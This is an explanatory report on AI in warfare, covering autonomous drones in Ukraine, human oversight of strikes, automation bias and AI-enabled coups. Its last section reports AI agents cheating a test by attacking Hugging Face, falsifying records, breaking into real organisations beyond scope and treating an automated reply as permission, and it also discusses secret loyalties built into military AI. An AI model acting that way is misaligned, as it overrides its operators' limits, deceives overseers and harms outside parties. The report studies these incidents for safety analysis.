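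In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The ministry gave no starting number. If total hits stayed the same, AI-guided drones would now make 10% of them if they made 1% in January, or 50% if they made 5%. The ministry is also promoting the technology, so it has a reason to choose a flattering figure.

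Other signs suggest that the growth is real, whatever its size. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), though that figure also comes from the ministry. The newsletter Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous attack drones repeatedly hitting Russian supply lines in July.

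The ministry made its claim when it announced the results of a trial it had run with Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if it scored two hits within three attempts, and six of the seven companies that took part did so.

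If a drone hits with probability $p$, its maker passes this test with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $p = 0.75$ this is 84%, so at the hit rates in the CSIS study, about six out of seven companies would pass on average. But the test was so small that six or more would still pass one time in 16 if every company's drones hit only half the time.

As Censor.NET and LB.ua describe it, the trial tested whether a drone could hit a moving vehicle, not whether it could pick the right one. Neither outlet mentions jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles.

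### Who chooses the target

Picking the right vehicle matters most for drones such as the Hornet, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply lorries. The Hornet costs about €5,000 and comes from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence analysis company Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026). If so, software selects the lorry within an area chosen by a person, which makes the Hornet an autonomous weapon under both the Red Cross's and the Pentagon's definitions.

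Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* gives a different account, based on a German journalist's reading of footage from a Ukrainian unit. The software marks possible targets in green on a live video feed. The drone steers itself into a target only after the operator selects it, which turns the marking red. That would put a human in the loop. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, which draws partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, adds that the Hornet doesn't need a permanent link to its operator.

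All three accounts could be true if the drone waits for its operator while it has a link and searches alone when it has none. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI drones in general work this way, with the operator guiding the drone to the area and the drone looking for the target by itself if they lose contact. He thinks armies will still need operators for years, because a drone travelling 200 kilometres alone might go wrong and threaten civilians or its own side.

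It is unclear how often Hornets strike without an operator's choice. The Ukrainian ministry says that a human makes the decision to use AI-guided weapons, but that would be true even if the human only launched the drone towards an area.

The evidence of autonomy is better for the V2U, a Russian drone, because Ukrainian technicians have examined the hardware of intercepted ones. They found computers that could run recognition software, but none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control the drone. Soldiers have also seen V2Us choose targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise one another. Bondar's 2025 study found no autonomy on the battlefield, but her *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone and keeps using it even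 though it has killed or injured civilians.

The V2U is still a small part of the war. A Ukrainian expert estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukraine alone built about 5,500 drones of all kinds a day in 2024. The V2U also can't do everything a pilot and a planning staff can, but a weapon can be autonomous with much less ability than that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack for itself, although the V2U comes closest.

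Examining the hardware can also show that a weapon is less autonomous than its maker suggests. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for its large Orion drone and promoted plans for drone swarms that would divide tasks among themselves. Ukrainian specialists who took apart downed Orions found no advanced onboard computers, and Bondar found no evidence that the swarms had reached the front.

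### Russia's newer drones and their mistakes

Russia has since put AI into drones that it uses in larger numbers. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with an AI module to June 2025, and says that a 2026 model, the Geran-4, finds and strikes targets on its own. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute says that by December 2026 Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv. He expects Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027, and says it wants to put AI into these weapons for an advantage over Ukrainian air defences.

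He also said that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. He gave no rate, but even a fairly low one would endanger civilians in a city. Suppose a drone passes 100 vehicles, ten of them military. Its software recognises nine of the ten and mistakes 5% of the other 90, or four or five vehicles, for military ones. About a third of the vehicles it might attack are then civilian. An operator watching the video could reject some of the false targets, but a V2U has no operator.

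The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software matches camera images to stored examples and doesn't understand a situation the way an operator does. Better matching would reduce the mistakes in the example above, but it would not enable the drone to detect that a military lorry was carrying prisoners.

### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system can influence a strike without controlling any weapon. In 2025 CSIS expected Ukrainian systems to start proposing targets in order of priority and a weapon for each. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russia has concentrated on separate programs for single battlefield tasks, which speed up the kill chain without automating all of it. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Zelenskyy has warned AI could lead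 battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

The role of such software in the 2026 war with Iran is much less clear. The Pentagon's use of Claude and the wording of its targeting doctrine do not show which strikes, if any, began with a proposal from software.

The question of AI's role is most serious for the strike on the elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg's June report on military AI did not establish the cause, so it is not evidence either that AI chose the school or that AI had no part in the strike.

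Several explanations for the strike on the school would fit what is known. Planners might have relied on an old record that listed the building as part of the naval base next to it. Software might have proposed the building and a person might have approved it. Or the weapon might have missed its intended target. To tell these apart, investigators would need the military's record of the building, anything the software produced about it, and an account of who approved the strike and what they checked. Even if the Pentagon is right that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, a person may still have approved a bad suggestion from the software.

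### The human work that remains

People still do most of the assessment, the last step of the kill chain. An attack drone destroys itself, so somebody has to study its final pictures or send another drone to look. The Hornet's video lasts until moments before impact, which helps its operators judge the result. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, AI also analyses satellite and drone images of damage, partly to estimate what rebuilding will require.

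The kill chain leaves out most of the other work that a drone attack requires. Before a drone can find anything, people have to build it from parts from many countries. The V2U has a Chinese motor and Chinese batteries. Bondar identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and over half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Crews then have to arm the drone and set it up for launch. The V2U and the Hornet both launch from a catapult.

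Long-range attacks need even more preparation. A Ukrainian drone flying deep into Russia typically follows a route with more than 1,000 points to avoid air defences. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that analysts he has never met usually send him a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the mission minute by minute. The Lyutyi flies parts of the route by itself, but when CSIS studied it, people still did most of the steering on the final approach.

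Ground robots are less advanced. The Ukrainian company TENCORE says its navigation software guided robots on a 17-hour combat mission in August 2026, which it calls the first military operation of its kind. But Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that the company is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, a communications link or satellite navigation. TENCORE says this ability is the main thing missing for most of the missions soldiers have requested. Its robots can already unload cargo automatically at the end of a trip, but nobody has yet asked for one that does so when communications are down.

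Repairs, training and software updates also take people. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030 for civilian and military work. Drones have not replaced the rest of the army either. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent improvement more to combining drones better with infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves.

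Automation has so far removed much of the pilot's work and some of the analyst's, but every attack still depends on a large workforce. An AI system that seized an army's command network today could misuse drones that were already in the air and still had a link. It could not reach a V2U in flight, because the V2U has no link, so it would have to change the software before launch. Either way, it could fight only with weapons that people had already armed and prepared. To keep fighting for weeks, it would need thousands of people to keep building, loading and launching more, or robots that can do those jobs, which neither army has.

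## Whether people can still step in

People still arm and launch the drones in Ukraine, and any of them could refuse. Once the weapons are in the air, whether anyone can still step in depends on how many there are, how many seconds are left, whether the radio works, and whether the person at the screen is really checking.

### Approving a hundred strikes at once

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 weapons pick their targets at the same moment. If a single supervisor has 20 seconds to stop the strikes and needs 10 seconds to check each target, they can check only two of the 100.

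The other 98 weapons hold their fire if every strike needs approval, but strike unchecked if the supervisor has only a veto. Requiring approval protects people on the ground however fast the battle moves, but it leaves the army with two usable weapons out of 100. If the targets were missiles heading for a ship, 98 would get through. An officer facing this will want to change the rule, or will spend a fifth of a second on each target and approve every strike without looking.

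Now suppose jamming has cut half the links and the supervisor cannot tell which. Of the two strikes she checks, she can veto one on average, and about a quarter of the time she can veto neither. If her screen showed which links still worked, she could pick two weapons with working links and veto both strikes.

More generally, if she picks blindly, the share of strikes that people can both check and veto is

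$$q \times \frac{sT}{cN}$$

where $N$ is the number of strikes, $s$ the number of supervisors, $T$ the time available, $c$ the time each check takes and $q$ the share of links that work. (The fraction cannot exceed 1, because nobody needs to check a strike twice.) In the example, the share is 1%.

The share of strikes the supervisor can veto rises to 10% if the army launches ten weapons instead of 100. If she has ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, she can check 60 strikes and veto 30 of them. Fifty supervisors could check all 100 strikes even in 20 seconds, but these weapons were attractive because they needed fewer trained people, and the army would lose that advantage. Commanders can also reduce the number of strikes that need checking. If they send 90 of the weapons over open sea to attack only warships, the supervisor can spend her 20 seconds on the ten near a port. She will still check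 only two of those ten, which is a reason to launch fewer weapons there.

Real operators may have longer than this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite reports that the US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, in the war with Iran to give commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. They also doubt the well-known claim that operators of Lavender, software Israel used in Gaza to find suspected fighters, had only seconds per target. They think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, more time for each check would have changed little, because operators would still have accepted the same uncertainty.

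### Watching without checking

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. A supervisor who can only veto a strike is especially vulnerable to the second mistake, because the strike goes ahead unless she acts.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the software that tracked aircraft and told friend from foe, and partly to an established habit of relying on the automated settings. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), humans were in the loop both times, but because of the automation they did not properly understand what the system was doing. After the second accident, the military in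 effect took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Accidents like these don't show how often supervision fails. To measure how readily people follow a machine, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones and practised on five examples with feedback. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human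 analyst, and could then change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

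Many people had good reason to take advice and change their answers, though, because in the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than tossing a coin. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on machines than about how often this reliance would cause a wrong strike.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. But only about half the advice was wrong. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI in a statistical model.

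This is some evidence that training helps, but the cadets were volunteers from one course and took the test three years after the civilians, so the study cannot show that training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These numbers seem too high to measure distrust. About half the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 44% of all trials would mean rejecting nearly nine-tenths of it. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of those trials they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

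Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-placed trust, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Trusting a real system more because it has been tested would serve officers well only if the testing was thorough and honest.

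The experiment differs from a real veto in two ways. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a supervisor may see the software's choice first. The experiment also could not measure failures to act, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, and these are the main danger with a veto. A supervisor four hours into a shift might do much worse than a cadet taking a 12-minute survey.

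More accurate software may not solve the problem. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these mistakes with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A supervisor who has watched 999 correct strikes is unlikely to expect an error in the next one. The total number of errors may still fall, but she will catch a smaller share of them. A console could hide the software's answer until the supervisor has identified the target herself. That would make her look, but it takes time, and she may have only 20 seconds for 100 strikes.

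### Calling a weapon back

A jammer covers an area, so the links there fail together, whereas the illustration treated each link as failing independently. If all 100 links work in half of the battles and none work in the other half, the supervisor can still veto one strike per battle on average. But in the battles where no links work, she cannot stop any strikes or recall the weapons.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already listed degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure its guidelines were meant to address, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Armies have a reason to be wary of making recall too easy, because an enemy who forged the order could call off a whole attack. Encryption makes forgery much harder, but it doesn't prevent jamming. Russia's V2U drone has no communications link that an enemy could jam or use to send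 forged orders, which makes it harder for either side to stop.

A recall order also works only if the software follows it. CNAS mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent deleted her emails at high speed and did not stop when she asked it to.

### The battlefield singularity

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and is now at the Center for a New American Security. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for people to control and machines make most of the decisions in large-scale fighting.

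Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s. Scharre expects this narrow use of autonomy to grow until thousands of drones on each side find targets and react to one another along a whole front. People could still change the drones' general instructions, but they could not intervene in the fighting as it happened.

He compares this with high-speed share trading, where programs react to one another within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges now suspend trading when prices swing too far. In a "flash war", two sides' machines could escalate the fighting in the same way, but no outside authority could stop it.

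Scharre thought all this was decades away. He expected more drones with somewhat more autonomy over the next five to ten years, and perhaps isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms might follow in 15 to 20 years, and something like the battlefield singularity in 30 or 40. He expected it much sooner in cyberspace, where software doesn't have to move heavy objects.

The early part of this timetable already looks slow, since Russia was probably using dozens of V2Us a day months before the interview. But a drone that hunts alone is much simpler than thousands that coordinate, so this is only weak evidence about the later stages. The larger disagreement is about how much AI will speed up weapons research. The research organisation Forethought thinks AI researchers smarter than people are plausible within five or ten years, and expects millions of them to produce military advances at an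 unprecedented rate. If that happens, Scharre's estimate is probably much too long.

Even then, missiles and troops would take time to move. Scharre thinks an exchange of missiles might last several hours and a ground invasion at least days. Leaders who could not stop an individual strike might therefore still have time to decide whether to launch the next wave. They would need reliable information, and much of it would have passed through AI systems.

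### Why both sides might remove people

Scharre says that American officers mostly want people to stay in control, because machines make mistakes and nobody knows how they will behave against a real enemy. But he also sees strong pressure to hand control to machines. He recalls that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster.

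Two rival countries can both end up removing people from control even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose each country scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both keep people in control, each scores 3, and if both remove them, each scores 2. If only one removes them, it gains the upper hand and scores 4, while its rival scores 1. Whatever its rival does, a country scores one point more by removing people, so both remove them and score 2 instead of 3.

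The scores depend on the machines being useful. If a faster machine shoots down its own side's aircraft, as the Patriot did, removing people may bring no advantage. If the danger of an accidental war takes two points off the score of any country that removes people, keeping them becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Scharre considers human control especially important in a crisis, because a commander can tell people to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means.

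*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A country could want this without trusting the other side's officers, as long as it considered them less dangerous than machines without compassion. The proposal makes sense as a bargain, but neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it.

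American policy promotes both the military use of AI and human judgement in that use. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons that stress human judgement, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon announced the same month what its AI chief called a network of AI agents, which would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09 also requires a review every year, CSIS notes. These reviews could lead to tighter rules after an accident, or looser ones each time a rival moves ahead.

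### Armies that cannot refuse

Armies have squads, companies and battalions partly because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers directly. Scharre points out that a swarm would not need these layers. A general could then command a large force without the sergeants and captains who might question an order.

Automation is already reducing the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that, before the war with Iran, 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Someone who wanted to misuse the smaller team would have far fewer people to persuade.

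Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Their reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders limits what any leader can do. If machines loyal to one person could do all this work, that person would no longer need anyone's consent. A general strike would achieve little, because machines could replace the strikers. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup.

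The argument assumes AI far more capable than today's and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It does not require an army entirely of machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Forethought describes several ways a small group might gain such a force. A head of state might insist that military robots obey him personally. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into the software. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might seize the army's existing robots, especially if most of the robots share the same flaws. Or a company might build its own army in automated factories, with no employees to raise the alarm.

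Military robots could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they first entered service. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry as tension with a rival grows. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, in some circumstances the robots will obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal.

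Human soldiers have never been a perfect safeguard. By Forethought's count, they took part in more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In mature democracies, though, even attempts are rare, because soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect others to be. These countries would therefore lose the most by replacing soldiers with machines that obey one person. A country with frequent coups might gain from machines that reliably followed the law, if it could trust whoever trained them.

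### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto. Armies would use AI from more than one company to develop their systems, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's AI could not spread to every system. The systems would refuse to break the law or to help anyone plant a secret loyalty. Independent auditors with access to the training data would search for such loyalties, and governments would use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers discovered them.

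Requiring several people to approve a decision would be far too slow for shooting down missiles. But the requirement could be limited to decisions that rarely have to be made within seconds, such as sending robots into the capital or changing whom they obey.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but hopes that some will last because other people would have to agree to change them. Its example is the terms on which a company supplies AI to a government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 casts doubt on this example. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company, and it had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Terms of service therefore protect little unless most leading suppliers insist on them.

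The same dispute showed that armies may also not want machines that refuse orders. Forethought admits that commanders may be reluctant to let AI judge whether an order is legal, particularly in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about the law. A system could lose a battle by refusing too readily or help to overthrow the government by refusing too rarely.

Fujimoto and Benz are more concerned with keeping people able to disobey. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Procedure required him to report an attack, but he called the warning a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

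Scharre adds details that help explain how Petrov could do this. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. An attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, and the ground radar stations he called had detected nothing. Even so, he later put the chance that the attack was real at about 50%. He needed a few minutes, a second source of information and a job in which the alarm had to pass through him, and an automated system could remove all three.

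Fujimoto and Benz ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow this kind of disobedience. They question whether anyone should build a system that would be too dangerous if it did. The same freedom would also let an officer ignore a real attack, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence want to rule out. Designers could still route the alarm through a person and give that person an independent source to check, which is roughly what Petrov had.

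### Limits that engineers can build in

Before a weapon is launched, engineers can restrict what it is able to do, which is a more practical answer to failing links and distracted supervisors. How well these limits work in combat depends largely on whether they need a radio link and whether the enemy can exploit them.

| Limit | Does it need a link? | Does it survive combat? |
|---|---|---|
| Short operating time | No | Yes, but it also shortens the weapon's range |
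| Little ammunition | No | Yes, but total harm still grows with the number of weapons |
| Fixed area | No, but the weapon must know where it is | Partly, because enemies jam or fake satellite navigation |
| Giving up the attack when the link fails | No | Rarely for attack drones, because jamming would defeat them |
| Remote shutdown | Yes | Only while the link works |
| Physical disabling | No | Only where people can reach the weapon |

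A time limit is the most dependable limit, particularly if engineers build it into the hardware. It also limits the area a weapon can reach. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometres of its launch site, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If it can fly for only five minutes, a sixth of the time, the area shrinks to about 220 square kilometres, a thirty-sixth of the original.

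This is no use for a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres to reach its target area. Engineers could instead let the warhead arm itself only during a short period after the drone is due to arrive. For most of its flight, the drone could then do damage only by crashing.

Ammunition limits work well for single weapons. A drone that destroys itself can attack only once, and a ground robot with 200 rounds must stop when it has fired them. As long as people do the reloading, they also get another chance to refuse. But a limit of one warhead per drone does little to restrain an army that launches thousands of drones without supervision.

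It is harder to decide what a drone should do after it loses its link. A surveillance drone can fly home. If an attack drone did the same, the enemy could defeat it with a cheap jammer, which is why armies want terminal guidance. As a compromise, a drone that has lost its link could attack only a target that a person had already marked, and otherwise crash in an empty place or make its warhead safe. A person would still have approved the target but could no longer call off the attack. This restriction would also stop drones from searching for new targets alone, which is their most aggressive use, so an army under pressure might switch it off.

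Physically disabling a weapon works best when people are near it. A ship's crew can cut the power to a gun, and technicians can remove the batteries from drones in a warehouse. Guards could stop these people, and if the guards were armed robots, the technicians might not get near the drones.

Cyber weapons offer some evidence that limits set beforehand can hold when nobody can call a weapon back. CNAS compares Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iranian centrifuges, with NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. Both spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries, but its designers built in several safeguards that kept it from causing damage there. NotPetya had none and caused $10 billion of damage around the world. But Stuxnet's designers could describe the equipment they wanted to damage very precisely. The description a drone uses to find a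 military lorry is much vaguer, and a civilian lorry may fit it.

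## Whether AI systems would act against their operators

If a drone hits the crew that launched it, it may have malfunctioned, an outsider may have taken it over, or the AI directing it may have attacked the crew to serve an aim of its own. The wreckage might look the same in all three cases, but the AI is a party to the conflict only in the third, because nobody intended the attack in the first and the outsider intended it in the second.

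Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the army has lost some control whether its AI malfunctioned, was hacked or pursued other aims, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better testing reduces malfunctions and better computer security keeps hackers out, while an AI with other aims might pass every test that it recognised as a test.

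The evidence about AI systems with aims other than their operators' comes mainly from hacking tests, because testers record the systems' actions and written reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that work through a task step by step) on a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents shared ideas on the message board described earlier. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its internal systems.

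Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked a real company mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they expected the program to check their records and reject any answer that came from cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

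The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help everyone on the board cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though no operator had ordered it. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

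Some agents also took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. But these agents usually gave up little, because the agents that organised the experiments looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed the scoring program would reject them anyway.

At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. They were trying to fool the scoring program. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But a person who relies on a false record is misled even if it was meant for the scoring program. METR also had to use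 AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the material, and it could not rule out subtler falsification. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The attack lost most of its force on 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents needed OpenAI's computers to keep running, however well they cooperated.

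### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The testers had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

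Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its harmful program ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was unrelated to the exercise.

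Anthropic saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own" and considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. The interpretation is still plausible for most of what happened, because the models were following an instruction to break in. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after discovering that its target was real, when a person would be expected to stop.

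The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in July, when it compared seven models over 122 runs. It deliberately left internet access on to give the models the tools a human attacker would have. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless recorded 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI traced the attempts to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent cases.

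The programmer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising, pointing out that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had given the agents an open connection. That explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they left the target they had been given.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September AISI published tests of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, against simulated targets. AISI counted how often a model completed a supply chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people will install) against targets outside its assignment. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope.

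These figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If both OpenAI models had tried in half of their runs, Astra would have reached 29.2% by succeeding in 58% of its attempts, and Sol would have reached 6.3% by succeeding in 13%. Astra, the newer model, would then be better at hacking but no less obedient than Sol, though the reason for its higher rate would make little difference to the target.

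Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An army that adds an approval step to an AI system would have to make sure that only a person can answer, and that a vague answer is treated as a refusal.

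OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests, finding that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because a model might behave better in ordinary office work and worse in a hacking exercise with its safeguards off. Using a model in a weapon is more like the hacking exercise.

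AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better if it thinks somebody is grading it.

### Exceeding orders and having other aims

The Hugging Face agents were misaligned in the sense used here, because OpenAI never intended them to pass by cheating. But they were only trying to get a passing score on a task that people had given them, and they ignored its limits. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. So there is good evidence that current AI systems sometimes go beyond their orders to get a task done, but none of the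 incidents described here shows an AI system trying to fight people.

Even a small unintended aim in an AI weapon could do great harm without amounting to a rebellion. For example, a system that plans strikes might be rewarded for each rocket launcher it reports destroyed. It might then learn to hit wrecks, which are easier to find, or to alter the damage reports. Its commanders would believe they were winning until the surviving launchers opened fire, and they could lose a battle as a result.

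A war against people would require much more than that. The AI would need a goal that lasted beyond a single task and that people were obstructing, and it would have to prefer fighting to the alternatives.

### Language models in simulated wars

War games come closer to testing whether AI systems would decide to fight. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, in ways the researchers found hard to predict.

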